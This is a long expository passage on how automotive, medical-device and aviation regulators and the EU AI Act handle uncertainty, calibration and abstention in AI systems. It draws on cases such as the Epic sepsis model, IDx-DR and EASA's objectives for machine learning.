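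ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends this approach to components that use AI. It covers requirements, training and test data, the safety argument, and monitoring after release. A PAS, or publicly available specification, is a provisional document that ISO must eventually turn into a full standard or withdraw. UL 4600, a US standard whose third edition appeared in 2023, requires a safety case for vehicles that drive without human supervision and lists many hazards the case must address. These three documents are voluntary unless a law, a contract or an approval authority requires manufacturers to follow them.

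UN Regulation No. 157 is binding in the countries that apply it. It took effect in January 2021 and covers systems that drive by themselves in a motorway lane until they ask the driver to take over. Such a system must detect conditions that shorten its sensing range and compensate for them, for example by slowing down, handing back control or refusing to start. NHTSA suspects that Tesla's monitor fails to do something similar. The regulation would not apply to supervised FSD, because the driver remains responsible throughout. UN Regulation No. 171 covers that kind of driver assistance.

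UN negotiators have also drafted a broader regulation for automated driving systems, which they aimed to adopt in June 2026. It relies on a safety case, an audit of the manufacturer's safety management, and reports from vehicles in use.

None of these documents sets a maximum expected calibration error (ECE) or confident-error rate. The developer proposes a measure and a limit, and the assessor judges whether they are adequate. This flexibility is reasonable, because the acceptable rate depends on what the vehicle does with a wrong output. But unless someone requires it, a manufacturer can comply without measuring how accurate its high-confidence outputs are in fog.

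### Approval before sale, or recall afterwards

Countries that apply the UN regulations use type approval, in which an authority examines a manufacturer's vehicle type and documents before sale. Germany's vehicle authority granted the first approval under Regulation No. 157 in December 2021, to a Mercedes-Benz system.

In the US, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards and can then sell them without NHTSA's approval. The agency can act later if a vehicle violates a standard or has a safety defect. At the time of the NTSB's 2019 report, there was no federal standard for automated driving and no proposed test procedure. NHTSA's 2017 policy listed 12 safety elements for companies to consider, but the self-assessments were voluntary and did not need approval. The agency adopted a standard for automatic emergency braking in 2024, but the Tesla investigation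 does not rest on any such standard, so NHTSA has to show a defect.

Showing a defect takes time. NHTSA must conduct an engineering analysis before it can pursue a recall (Chakraborty, 2026, *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe*). If the manufacturer refuses to recall its vehicles, NHTSA first issues an initial decision that a defect exists, and must then by law invite public comments and let the manufacturer dispute the finding. In April 2026, NHTSA issued an initial decision on a type of air bag inflator after learning of twelve ruptures that had killed ten people and severely injured two (NHTSA, 2026).

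A perception failure is harder to prove than a burst inflator. The inflator leaves fragments, but a car that failed to detect a vehicle in glare may look like any other car in a rear-end crash unless its data survive and someone labels them correctly. Two years and seven months passed between the fatal Tesla crash of November 2023 and the letter of July 2026, and Tesla was still selling FSD. During that time, NHTSA opened a second investigation into more than 50 reports of traffic violations with FSD engaged, according to KSL's *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes*.

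A recall can be quick when the manufacturer agrees, as Cruise did, and a software update can reach a whole fleet without workshop visits. Vehicles in use also encounter rare conditions that no approval test could include. Under type approval, however, the authority sees only what the manufacturer tested, and a later software update can change the behaviour it approved.

Type approval and US defect investigations differ mainly in who has to produce evidence about uncertainty, and when. Under type approval, an authority can refuse to approve a monitor until the manufacturer provides its threshold, its misses in each kind of weather and the delay before its alerts. NHTSA had to wait for crashes before it could demand much of the same information, although Tesla could have measured most of these figures before it removed the radar. If Tesla fails to answer, NHTSA can fine it up to $27,874 a day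 for each violation.

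## Medical devices: field studies and the regulator's response

NHTSA had to ask Tesla how often its monitor fails to detect poor visibility. Hospitals can answer such questions more easily because they keep a record of every patient, including those for whom a model raised no alarm. Researchers can search these records for patients who turned out to be ill and count how many the model missed.

### Counting the patients a sepsis model missed

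Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. Epic, a US maker of electronic health records, supplies hospitals with the Epic Sepsis Model, which estimates each patient's risk of sepsis. According to MedCity News (2021), the model calculates a new score every 15 minutes from vital signs, laboratory values and other data in the record. Each hospital chooses the score that triggers an alert. Raising this threshold reduces the number of alerts but misses more patients with sepsis.

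In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an external validation, which is a test by people who did not develop the model. They examined 38,455 hospital stays from 2018 and 2019 and used an alert threshold of 6. According to NHLBI, the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, 2,552 of the stays involved sepsis. The model missed 1,709 of these, or 67%, although it raised alerts in 18% of all stays. These figures imply roughly the following counts:

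| | Alert | No alert |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 843 | 1,709 |
| No sepsis | 6,100 | 29,800 |

Only about one alert in eight was for a patient with sepsis. Sepsis occurred in 6.6% of all hospital stays and in 5.4% of those without an alert, so the absence of an alert gave doctors almost no reassurance.

A different threshold would not have helped much. Epic had reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 76% to 83%, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, but the researchers measured 63%. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so guessing gives 50%. At 63%, any threshold low enough to catch most cases of sepsis also triggers alerts for a large share of the other patients.

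The researchers concluded that the model had "poor discrimination and calibration" (quoted in Jercich, *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*). Rescaling the scores, as in temperature scaling, could correct the calibration but not the discrimination, which is the model's ability to rank patients with sepsis above those without it.

The study looked back at old records, and the 67% is the share of sepsis cases for which the model gave no alert. Doctors and nurses recognise many cases without software, so the figure does not measure how many patients went undiagnosed or untreated.

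### When the company and the hospital define sepsis differently

Epic disputed the study, and part of the disagreement was over how to determine which patients had sepsis and when it began. The company had trained the model on hospital billing codes and set the onset of sepsis at the time when a clinician intervened. The Michigan team used criteria from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and from Medicare, the public insurer. One of the researchers conceded that Epic's analysis was not wrong by the company's own definition, but thought a definition based on billing codes was imprecise and of little clinical use.

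The definition of sepsis onset can make a model look better than it is. Suppose a patient develops sepsis at noon, the model raises an alert at 4 p.m., and a doctor starts treatment at 5 p.m. The alert came an hour early by Epic's definition, but four hours late by a definition based on the patient's condition.

*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) examined 145,885 visits to two public emergency departments in 2023. The model raised an alert in 2,253 of the 5,433 visits that involved sepsis, or 41%. When the researchers counted only alerts within a six-hour window for sepsis, the model's sensitivity fell to 14.7%. A safety case that used the 41% figure would include many alerts that came at the wrong time to help.

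Performance also varied between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the model's AUC in outside tests ranged from 47%, slightly worse than guessing, to 83%. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a comparison of nine hospitals, in which the model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common. The researchers suggest that sepsis is harder to distinguish from other problems in very sick patients. If so, the model is least reliable in the hospitals that need it most, much as the detector in the first section failed in fog.

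### A better model that still raises many false alarms

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in November 2022. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, the first version used the same fixed weights at every hospital, while the new one combines many decision trees and is trained on data from the hospital that uses it. Its training data also identify sepsis by an international clinical definition instead of billing codes. The Michigan researchers had criticised the earlier definition, but this does not prove that their study caused the change.

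*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested the new version on 227,091 hospital stays in four US health systems. The AUC was between 82% and 92%, a large improvement, but results still varied considerably between institutions, and most of the false-alarm burden remained. A model with a good AUC can still raise many false alarms when the disease is uncommon. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients develop sepsis, and a model with an AUC of about 90% catches 40 of them and wrongly flags 17% of the others. It raises about 160 false alarms, so only one alert in five is correct.

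A model can raise many false alarms without being overconfident. If a hospital sets its alert threshold at an estimated risk of 10%, most alerts for patients just above it will be false even if the model is calibrated, as the estimated risk implies. The danger is that staff stop responding. The validation study recommends silencing some alerts, but this changes the monitor, so a hospital that does it needs to count the missed cases again.

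Local training also makes approval harder. If each hospital trains its own version, different models share one product name, and a good result in one health system is only indirect evidence about the product's performance in another. The study recommends that each institution validate the model on its own patients, and notes that health systems commonly introduce such tools without doing this.

### Rejected photographs in Thai clinics

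Unlike sepsis models, which produce a score for every patient, systems that examine photographs can also decline to answer. Google tested one in Thailand that looks for diabetic retinopathy, retinal damage that can cause blindness in people with diabetes. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses at eleven clinics. According to Google's *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*, the fieldwork took place in Pathum Thani and Chiang Mai provinces, in partnership with Thailand's health ministry.

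The system rejected poor-quality photographs. This is a reasonable form of abstention, because a network that had to grade a blurred image might give a confident wrong answer, but it leaves the nurse with a patient who has no result. Beede and colleagues found that conditions in the clinics affected both the system's performance and the nurses' work. They studied working conditions, so they do not provide an error rate.

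A made-up example shows how rejections can reduce the number of cases found. Of 1,000 patients, 100 have the disease, and the system finds 90% of the cases it grades. If it rejects a fifth of all patients, regardless of whether they are ill, it finds 72 cases instead of 90, but its reported sensitivity is still 90%. The 20 rejected patients who have the disease depend on a second examination. If half of them attend one and the specialist finds every case, the total rises to 82.

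Google's approach later did well in Thailand's national screening programme. In *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, a prospective study funded by Google and a Bangkok hospital, the system found 91.4% of sight-threatening cases, compared with 84.8% for retina specialists. Both correctly cleared about 95% of the other patients. The researchers still warn that anyone introducing such a system widely must consider local conditions and how clinics work.

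### IDx-DR: a device that may decline to answer

In April 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, a system that detects diabetic retinopathy. It was the first diagnostic AI system in any field of medicine that the FDA allowed to work without a clinician interpreting the image. According to Retinal Physician's *FDA approves first AI device to detect diabetic retinopathy*, the doctor sees one of two messages if the photographs are good enough. One is that the software detected more than mild retinopathy and the patient should see an eye specialist, and the other is that the result is negative and the patient should return in 12 months. Neither message includes a confidence score.

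If the photographs are not good enough, the output is "insufficient quality". Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, describe the procedure that leads to it:

1. The operator takes two photographs of each eye and submits them.
2. A separate algorithm checks focus, colour, exposure and whether the right part of the retina is visible. If it rejects the images, the operator may try up to three times.
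3. If the images still fail, the operator widens the patient's pupils with eye drops and again has up to three attempts.
4. If these fail too, the system reports insufficient quality and gives no diagnosis.

According to *IDx-DR*, Innolitics' copy of the FDA's decision summary, the device's instructions call for the clinic to immediately retest a patient who gets no result or refer them to a specialist. The summary warns that a patient without a result after eye drops may have sight-threatening retinopathy or a cataract. A missing result is therefore treated as a reason for concern, as a safe fallback requires.

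The trial enrolled 900 people at ten primary care sites. The operators had never photographed an eye before and received four hours of training. Professional photographers then took wider, three-dimensional images of the same patients, and three expert readers graded these by majority vote. IDx, the manufacturer, paid for the trial, but an outside company locked the software beforehand and kept the results from IDx until the end.

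Of the 819 patients with both an IDx-DR diagnosis and an expert grade, 198 had more than mild retinopathy. IDx-DR detected 173 of them, a sensitivity of 87.4%. It correctly cleared 556 of the other 621, a specificity of 89.5%. It found all 16 patients with the most advanced form of the disease, although with so few patients the true miss rate could be as high as 17%.

An almost identical version had achieved a sensitivity of 97% on a laboratory dataset. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the trial's less experienced operators and partly to a stricter comparison, since the experts' images covered more than twice as much of the retina. A certifier relying on the laboratory results would have expected the system to miss 6 patients out of 198, but it missed 25 in the trial. In ordinary use, those 25 patients would have received a message telling them to come back in a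 year.

The trial's targets for IDx were 85% sensitivity and 82.5% specificity, but the statistical tests only had to show that the true values were above 75% and 77.5%. After a statistical adjustment, the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity ran from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the trial met its target without showing that the true sensitivity is above 85%.

### How abstention changes the reported accuracy

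The main figures leave out 33 patients for whom the system reported insufficient quality although the experts could grade their eyes. Ten of the 33 had more than mild retinopathy. That is enough information to recalculate the results:

| How the 33 patients count | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Left out, as in the main results | 173/198 = 87.4% | 556/621 = 89.5% |
| As errors | 173/208 = 83.2% | 556/644 = 86.3% |
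| As referrals to a specialist | 183/208 = 88.0% | 556/644 = 86.3% |

In the last row, the clinic follows the instructions and all patients keep their appointments. Abstention then slightly improves sensitivity but leads to 23 unnecessary referrals. If only half of the ten patients with the disease among the abstentions see a specialist, sensitivity is 85.6%. Counting abstentions as errors puts sensitivity below the 85% target, but the confidence interval would be about 78% to 88%, so the trial would still have ruled out a sensitivity of 75%.

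(The FDA's summary gives the number of these patients as 33 in one place and 38 in another. With 38, specificity in the lower two rows would be 85.7%.)

Abràmoff and colleagues report a worst case for the 40 people whom the experts could not fully grade. If the system had been wrong about all of them, sensitivity would have been 80.7%. This calculation leaves out the 33 patients whose images were of insufficient quality, so it doesn't cover abstention.

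Missing results were more common in some groups than in others. Among the 73 people without an analysable result, for either reason, 48% had a clouded lens or one that the experts could not assess, compared with 10% of the other participants. Black participants made up 47% of the 73 and 28% of the rest. The trial reports no significant difference by race, but in a simple comparison of these two shares, chance alone would produce a gap this large in only about 1 in 1,000 trials. A device that is equally accurate for every group it diagnoses can therefore still serve some groups worse by failing to give them a diagnosis more often.

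The system made 90 wrong diagnoses among the 852 patients with an expert grade, a confident-error rate (as defined in the first section) of 10.6%. Sixty-five were false alarms, which in ordinary use would lead to unnecessary appointments. The other 25, or 2.9% of patients, were missed cases, which are more serious. The FDA accepted this risk partly because retinopathy usually progresses slowly, so a repeat test offers another chance to find it. The same rate of missed cases would be hard to defend for sepsis, where a few hours can matter.

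### The special controls

The FDA attached conditions to the authorisation that apply to all later devices of this type. The agency calls them special controls, and they appear in eCFR's *Title 21*, the online edition of the federal regulations. The most relevant to uncertainty are:

- The manufacturer must report sensitivity, specificity and the predictive values, meaning the shares of positive and negative results that are correct, all with confidence intervals.
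- Clinical tests must reflect the expected conditions of use and measure how much results vary between operators and between cameras.
- The analysis must not treat several images of one patient as independent without a good reason.
- The manufacturer must provide training in taking good photographs and test how the training affects users' performance.
- A protocol must define which technical changes could significantly affect safety or effectiveness.
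- The labelling must explain what the device reports, warn about factors that affect image quality and summarise its performance for each output.

Several of these would have answered questions that arose about the Epic model only after hospitals had started using it. None sets a maximum abstention rate or requires calibration. Omitting calibration is understandable for a device that shows no score. A limit on abstention would be more useful, because the rate can change with a new version. Innolitics' *IDx-DR v2.3* reports that 95.18% of final submissions produced a result with a version from 2022, compared with 96.35% with its predecessor, which means the share of patients who received no diagnosis rose by about a third.

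In the test of how IDx-DR's results varied between operators and cameras, 24 patients each went through the procedure ten times. The results agreed in 99.6% of cases. This agreement is necessary, but it does not show whether the system is overconfident, because a system that misses the same diseased eye ten times in a row is also perfectly consistent.

### What the FDA's draft guidance asks about uncertainty

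In January 2025 the FDA published *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), draft guidance for all devices that use AI. It describes what manufacturers should include when they apply to sell a device. Such guidance is not binding, and "should" means that the FDA recommends a step but does not require it.

In its draft, the FDA asks developers to explain how they chose any thresholds for the model and to explain "any calibration of the model output". A developer who never calibrated the scores therefore has no calibration to explain. The FDA comes closer to asking for a measurement in its discussion of tests, where it says that software that predicts the course of a disease may need a calibration analysis and lists calibration plots among the suitable methods for continuous risk scores. It sets no limit for the ECE or any other measure.

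The draft also says that information on the uncertainty of a device's outputs helps reviewers interpret them. It suggests quantifying this uncertainty by repeating measurements with the same or different operators and devices. Repeated measurements would reveal an unstable output but, as the IDx-DR figures show, not one that is consistently and confidently wrong.

The FDA pays more attention to subgroups. It recommends reporting results separately by sex, age, race, ethnicity, disease severity, clinical site and equipment, because good results in one group can hide poor ones in another. It also suggests using data from at least three parts of the US. However, a subgroup's sample need not be large enough for a statistically firm result unless the manufacturer makes a specific claim about that subgroup. With only 20 patients from a subgroup, a device could be right every time and still have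 a true error rate of 14%.

The manufacturer should explain in the labelling what the output means, how the device performs at each threshold and in different groups, and its known limitations. If a hospital can change the threshold, users should be able to see which one is in force. This would help with products like Epic's, where a score of 6 may trigger an alert in one hospital but not in another. The draft's examples of performance measures for the label include sensitivity and AUC but not calibration, so a doctor might read the whole label without learning whether outputs displayed as 90% are correct about 90% of the time.

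Manufacturers should also show that users "receive, understand, interpret, and apply" the information correctly. For devices that help doctors read images, the FDA usually expects a study that compares readers with and without the device. Such studies address over-trust, but their average results can conceal it. In the mammography experiment by Taib and colleagues, readers did much worse on cancers the AI had missed. In a study with few such cases, the benefit of correct suggestions could outweigh this loss. Testing whether users understand a score also doesn't establish that the score is accurate. A doctor can understand what a score of 90% is supposed to mean and still be misled if the true figure is 70%.

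The draft is more demanding on abstention than the special controls for IDx-DR. It warns that an algorithm which discards "low-quality" images may be discarding difficult cases. Suppose a model recognises 160 of 200 patients with a skin disease, a sensitivity of 80%. The developer then adds a quality filter that rejects the images of 30 of these patients, including 25 the model would have missed. The model now recognises 155 of the remaining 170, so its reported sensitivity rises to 91%, although it finds five fewer patients.

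The FDA therefore recommends reporting the share of rejected cases and recalculating the results as if the model had got them all wrong. In this example, sensitivity would drop to 155/200, or 77.5%. For IDx-DR, the same calculation gives the 83.2% in the table above. Certifiers in any field could ask for this calculation, because it requires only the number of rejected cases and their correct labels.

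The draft treats monitoring after sale as good practice, but the FDA generally does not require a monitoring plan for devices that enter the market through the 510(k) route, as most AI devices do. Under this route, a manufacturer shows that its product is substantially equivalent to an existing one.

The final version is on the FDA's "B-list" of planned guidance documents, which the agency completes as resources permit, and it had apparently not appeared by early December 2026. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) has a similar name and is already final, in a version dated August 2025, but it deals with changes that a manufacturer plans to make to a model after authorisation.

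### What the public summaries leave out

Hospitals cannot see a manufacturer's full application. They depend largely on the summary that the FDA publishes for each device, and several audits have found that these summaries often omit basic results:

| Devices examined | Finding |
|---|---|
| 168 authorised in 2024 | Fewer than 20% disclosed complete sensitivity and specificity; 15.5% reported race or ethnicity |
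| 692 in an earlier review | 46.1% reported detailed performance results; 3.6% reported race or ethnicity |
| FDA-cleared devices in a 2025 audit | 95.5% did not report the demographics of the test population; 91.3% reported no assessment of bias |

The figures for 2024 come from *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*. *Transforming medical device clinical trials with agentic AI* cites the review of 692 devices, and the last row is from *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*. The percentages are not directly comparable, because "detailed performance results" is a looser criterion than complete sensitivity and specificity.

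These findings concern accuracy and demographics, not calibration. Calibration is probably reported even less often, since sensitivity and specificity are the standard measures for diagnostic devices and many summaries lack even those. An audit would have to count calibration results separately to confirm this inference.

When a device's public summary does not report calibration, a hospital cannot tell from public documents whether the device is overconfident. It has to ask the manufacturer or test the device on its own patients, as the Michigan researchers did. The manufacturer may still have measured calibration, and the model may be well calibrated even if the summary is poor. The 2025 audit acknowledges that summaries may omit information the FDA received.

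Longer summaries would not necessarily solve this. Lui and Wang (2026), in *The fairness paradox in public regulatory summaries*, suggest, as a hypothesis that needs testing, that a summary can be full of technical detail and still give outsiders little help in assessing a device. A hospital would learn more about uncertainty from a short table of scores against outcomes at each test site than from a long description of the network.

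Recalls and adverse-event reports are also an incomplete record of device errors. US manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions, but someone must first notice the error and connect it to the device. The FDA's draft notes that this is less likely when a process is highly automated, or when one professional uses the prediction and another sees the patient later. If IDx-DR misses a patient's disease and a specialist finds it a year later, it may look like a new illness, so nobody has a reason to file a report.

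## Regulatory texts: what aviation and cross-sector rules ask about uncertainty

Machine learning has hardly any service history in safety-critical aircraft functions, so aviation authorities, unlike hospitals and road regulators, have no record of failures to study. They have to write their rules before the first accidents, so the evidence from aviation consists of reports, drafts and standards.

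### A network as an imperfect sensor

In the report that EASA and Daedalean completed in 2021, Cima and colleagues do more than criticise reliance on monitors. They also propose treating a neural network as a sensor. No sensor is exact, but engineers can use one safely if they know how large its errors are and how they behave. For a network that estimates the distance to another aircraft, the starting point is:

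true distance = estimated distance + error

EASA uses the term "learning assurance" for the process that is meant to justify confidence in a trained model. At best it supports a statement of this form:

average error in operation < average error measured in development + margin

The margin shrinks as the dataset grows. The statement is about an average, so results can still be poor in part of the operational design domain (ODD). Cima and colleagues want developers to check for such regions separately.

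Aircraft systems rarely act on a single image. Conventional tracking software combines many estimates over time and usually assumes that their errors average zero, have a known spread and are uncorrelated between images. Suppose the distance estimates have a typical error of 50 metres and the tracker averages 25 of them. If the errors are uncorrelated, the typical error of the average is 50/√25, or 10 metres. If every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.5, it is about 36 metres. A tracker that assumes uncorrelated errors would still calculate 10 metres and so be overconfident, even if the network's stated uncertainty for each estimate were correct. If the network overestimates every distance by 30 metres in haze, averaging will not remove that error.

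Cima and colleagues distinguish two kinds of error. If an error is so isolated that changing a single pixel would correct it, the network will probably get the next image right. But if the network has seen little training data for the conditions, or the task is harder in them, it is likely to get the next images wrong too. Cima and colleagues recommend reducing errors of the second kind as far as possible, because tracking software cannot average them out.

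Some uncertainty comes from the camera. The report shows a helicopter that occupies one pixel of a 12-megapixel image. No network can reliably recognise a helicopter from one pixel, so the safety case has to state the distance beyond which the camera is no longer useful.

### When a score counts as a probability

Cima and colleagues accept softmax scores as a measure of uncertainty only if the scores are calibrated. They write that "the calibration of confidences should always be carefully analyzed", especially when tracking software will use the scores.

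A calculation shows why that use matters. Suppose a camera network reports an aircraft with a score of 0.99, but only 90% of its outputs with that score are correct. A radar reading then suggests empty sky, and such a reading is 20 times as likely without an aircraft as with one. If both possibilities were equally likely beforehand and the two sensors err independently, the software divides the camera's odds by 20:

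| Camera's probability | Odds before radar | Odds after radar | Combined probability of an aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (as reported) | 99 to 1 | 4.95 to 1 | 83% |
| 0.90 (as measured) | 9 to 1 | 0.45 to 1 | 31% |

The inflated score makes the system override a radar that is probably right. Here the result is a false alarm, but a network equally overconfident that the sky is empty would override a radar that has detected an aircraft.

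The report's definition of calibration needs correcting before anyone copies it into a standard. It counts an output as correct if the true class scores above 0.5, which works for two classes. But in one of the report's three-class examples, the system outputs "fixed-wing" with scores of 0.4 for a fixed-wing aircraft, 0.3 for a rotorcraft and 0.3 for background. Under the definition, that output would be incorrect even if the picture showed a fixed-wing aircraft. A standard should count an output as correct when the class the system reports is the true one.

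Developers can also train a network to estimate its own uncertainty as an extra output. According to Cima and colleagues, this "only makes sense assuming in-distribution data". The network learns where it tends to be wrong from its training examples, so it can't learn this for inputs unlike those examples. A separate check for out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs must therefore come first, and the uncertainty estimate is meaningful only for inputs that pass.

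The final error rate then depends on that check. If 1% of images are out-of-distribution and the check catches 90% of them, 1 image in 1,000 gets past it and receives a score that nobody has justified. If the network is confidently wrong on half of these, they alone produce a confident-error rate of 1 in 2,000, however well calibrated the network is on familiar images.

The 2021 report is research. Its disclaimer states that it creates no expectations about any future certification.

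### EASA's objectives of 2024

EASA turned much of this research into objectives for applicants. The current full version is EASA's *guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, also called Concept Paper Issue 02, which appeared in March 2024. Level 1 covers systems that assist a person, such as a display of nearby traffic. At Level 2, the system can take decisions or actions itself under human oversight. These objectives deal most directly with uncertainty ("AI/ML constituent" means the part of the system that contains the model):

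| Objective | What the applicant should provide |
|---|---|
| EXP-04 | "an indication of the level of confidence in the AI/ML constituent output" |
| EXP-05 | A monitor that checks whether inputs are "within the specified ODD boundaries", in both range and distribution |
| EXP-06 | A monitor that checks whether outputs stay within the specified performance boundaries |
| EXP-07 | A monitor that checks whether outputs are "within the specified operational level of confidence" |
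| EXP-08 | A record of what these three monitors report |
| EXP-18 | Training and instructions with "procedures for handling possible outputs" of the monitors for the ODD and for confidence |
| EXP-19 | Information about unsafe operating conditions, early enough for the user to take "appropriate corrective action" |

The words "range and distribution" in EXP-05 matter for the fog example in the first section, where an operator moved a vehicle from a region with 5% fog to one with 30%. If the ODD allows fog, every image is within range and only the proportions have changed. A monitor that counts foggy images over days or weeks would detect the change, because 30 foggy images among 100 independent ones are practically impossible at a true rate of 5%. But it would be too slow to help with the current image.

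EXP-06 is hard to meet because a system in flight has no correct answers to check its outputs against. A traffic detector could compare its results with the positions that many aircraft broadcast, but this would not show how often it misses gliders and drones that broadcast nothing.

Under the recording objectives, EXP-08 and EXP-09, an aircraft would keep the monitors' results and enough data to reconstruct the inputs and outputs before an accident. Investigators would then have the kind of evidence that was missing from the published record of the Tempe crash. EASA also wants manufacturers to use data from daily operation to detect when inputs drift from the original assumptions.

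### How an overconfident model could pass

None of these objectives specifies a calibration measure or a numerical limit. EXP-04 calls for a level of confidence based on measurements or on "quantification of the level of uncertainty", but does not explicitly require comparing that level with how often the outputs are correct. An assessor could argue that a raw softmax score does not quantify uncertainty until this comparison is made, and an applicant could reply that EXP-04 does not require it.

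In the first section's example, a monitor built to EXP-07 with a specified confidence level of 0.9 would work as intended and still miss all 80 confident errors. The wording of these objectives omits the 2021 report's warning about calibration, which would have addressed this problem.

EASA's concept paper suggests that the amount of detail in an explanation can depend on the user's general trust in the system, since a user who trusts it might accept a shorter explanation. The experiments on automation bias suggest caution, because a design that follows this advice might give fewer details to people who trust an overconfident system too much, even though they need those details most.

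Other objectives require evidence from the whole ODD, which could expose local overconfidence. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) explains that EASA suggests dividing the ODD into small cells, each a combination of conditions, and checking the data and the model's stability in each. The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of conditions, so ten conditions with five ranges each give 5^10, or about 9.8 million cells. By the rule of three, showing an error rate below 1% in every cell would take about 300 error-free tests per cell, or 2.9 billion in total. Many combinations never occur, such as snow at 35 °C, but a developer still has to decide which cells to merge or skip, and a merged or skipped cell could contain a region of overconfidence.

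Tools for this work are immature. In a two-year project for EASA, the MLEAP consortium of Airbus Protect and two partners tested methods for judging whether a dataset is complete and representative. Its final report of May 2024 identifies more than fifteen factors that affect this judgment. None of the tested methods could isolate even some of these factors, and all needed expert interpretation. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) notes that regulators have still not issued guidelines on which tools and methods developers should use to meet EASA's objectives.

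If a safety case relies on calibrated scores, the developer has to measure calibration both before and after converting the model to run on the aircraft's computer. In EASA's W-shaped development process, engineers collect data, train a model and verify it, then convert it and verify it again. The conversion often rounds the network's weights to save memory, which can change the scores. Cima and colleagues call it a fundamental requirement that performance guarantees survive the conversion.

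### Which of EASA's texts are binding

| Text | Date | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Concept Paper Issue 02 | March 2024 | Guidance that EASA can apply to individual projects |
| NPA 2025-07 | November 2025 | Proposed specifications; comments closed in March 2026 |
| Concept Paper, proposed Issue 03 | June 2026 | Draft guidance; comments closed in August 2026 |
| Second proposal | Planned for 2026 | Still to come in September 2026 |

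EASA describes Issue 02 as neither definitive nor detailed guidance, but may refer to it in a certification project. According to EASA's *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 2.0* (2023), concept papers are already applied to projects through special conditions, which are extra requirements for a design feature that existing rules do not cover. An objective that is voluntary for the industry can therefore become mandatory for the approval of a particular aircraft.

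Notice of proposed amendment (NPA) 2025-07 is EASA's first proposal for AI rules and contains detailed specifications for Level 1 and Level 2 systems. EASA's plan for the rulemaking task, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, names Issue 02 as the basis of the work, so the objectives above are likely to influence the final rules, though EASA can still change their wording. Halldale's *Amazon is Shaping Your AI Training Framework* reports that the group that helped draft the proposal included Boeing, Thales, Amazon and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

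The first proposal sets general standards, and the second is meant to apply them to individual areas of aviation. Bailey, in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, reported that EASA planned the second for 2026. In September, AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* still described it as a future step and noted that EASA had not yet responded to comments on the first.

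Proposed Issue 03 extends the guidance to Level 3, where the person responsible may be far away or absent. EASA (2026) announced it as the last concept paper planned under the current roadmap. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an essay on the opening chapters of Issue 03, describes two ideas that are relevant to overconfidence.

One is "delegated oversight", in which an independent system replaces the supervising person. Such a system is a runtime monitor with more authority, so its developers face the problem, discussed earlier, of showing that it catches the errors it should. No operator is present to catch the errors it misses.

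The other is credit for a "net safety benefit". If AI makes operations safer overall, EASA could lower its required assurance level by one step, though never for the most catastrophic failures. The argument for credit is reasonable, since a traffic detector that detects only half of the aircraft a pilot would overlook can still save lives. But the estimated benefit depends on the detector's measured performance. If an applicant calculates the benefit from inflated scores, an overconfident model will receive less of the scrutiny that might have revealed its overconfidence.

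### The FAA and the industry standard

In the US, the FAA published a roadmap for AI safety assurance in 2024. It distinguishes "learned" systems, which do not change after training, from "learning" systems, which keep changing in use. The FAA plans to begin with low-risk applications, gain experience and rely on industry standards where it can. The roadmap places no duties on applicants. EASA has gone further by publishing objectives that a developer can work through one by one, but neither authority has set a limit for calibration.

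Both are waiting for a joint standard from the industry committees SAE G-34 and EUROCAE WG-114, called ARP6983 in the US and ED-324 in Europe. Zietsman gives December 2026 as the target date, and in August Christensen and colleagues still described the standard as forthcoming. EASA intends to use such standards to complete its list of accepted ways to meet the objectives, so until this one is published, applicants have to agree on methods with the authority case by case.

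The draft excludes the two highest levels of criticality, so the first version will not help an applicant whose network could cause a catastrophic accident by itself. This exclusion is consistent with experience so far. Christensen and colleagues cite projects that fitted machine learning into conventional development assurance up to level C, the middle of five levels, for example to recognise signs beside a runway. They conclude that the standard verification methods are not sufficient at higher levels.

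### The EU AI Act

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act covers many industries and sets requirements for "high-risk" systems. Three articles deal with matters close to uncertainty:

- Article 13 requires the provider to tell the organisation that uses the system how accurate it is, by which measures, and which known or foreseeable circumstances could affect that accuracy.
- Article 14 requires a design that people can oversee effectively. They must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, override outputs and stop the system.
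- Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness throughout the system's life. The system must be as resilient as possible to errors and inconsistencies, and backup or fail-safe plans are one way to achieve this.

The word "calibration" does not appear in these requirements. The provider of the detector in the first section could correctly declare an average accuracy of 97.1%. If the provider knows that accuracy falls to 61% in fog, Article 13 requires a warning about fog. It does not explicitly require a warning that the confidence scores remain at 0.971 in fog, although these high scores make the errors hard to notice. A strict authority could derive such a duty from the general requirement that users be able to interpret the output.

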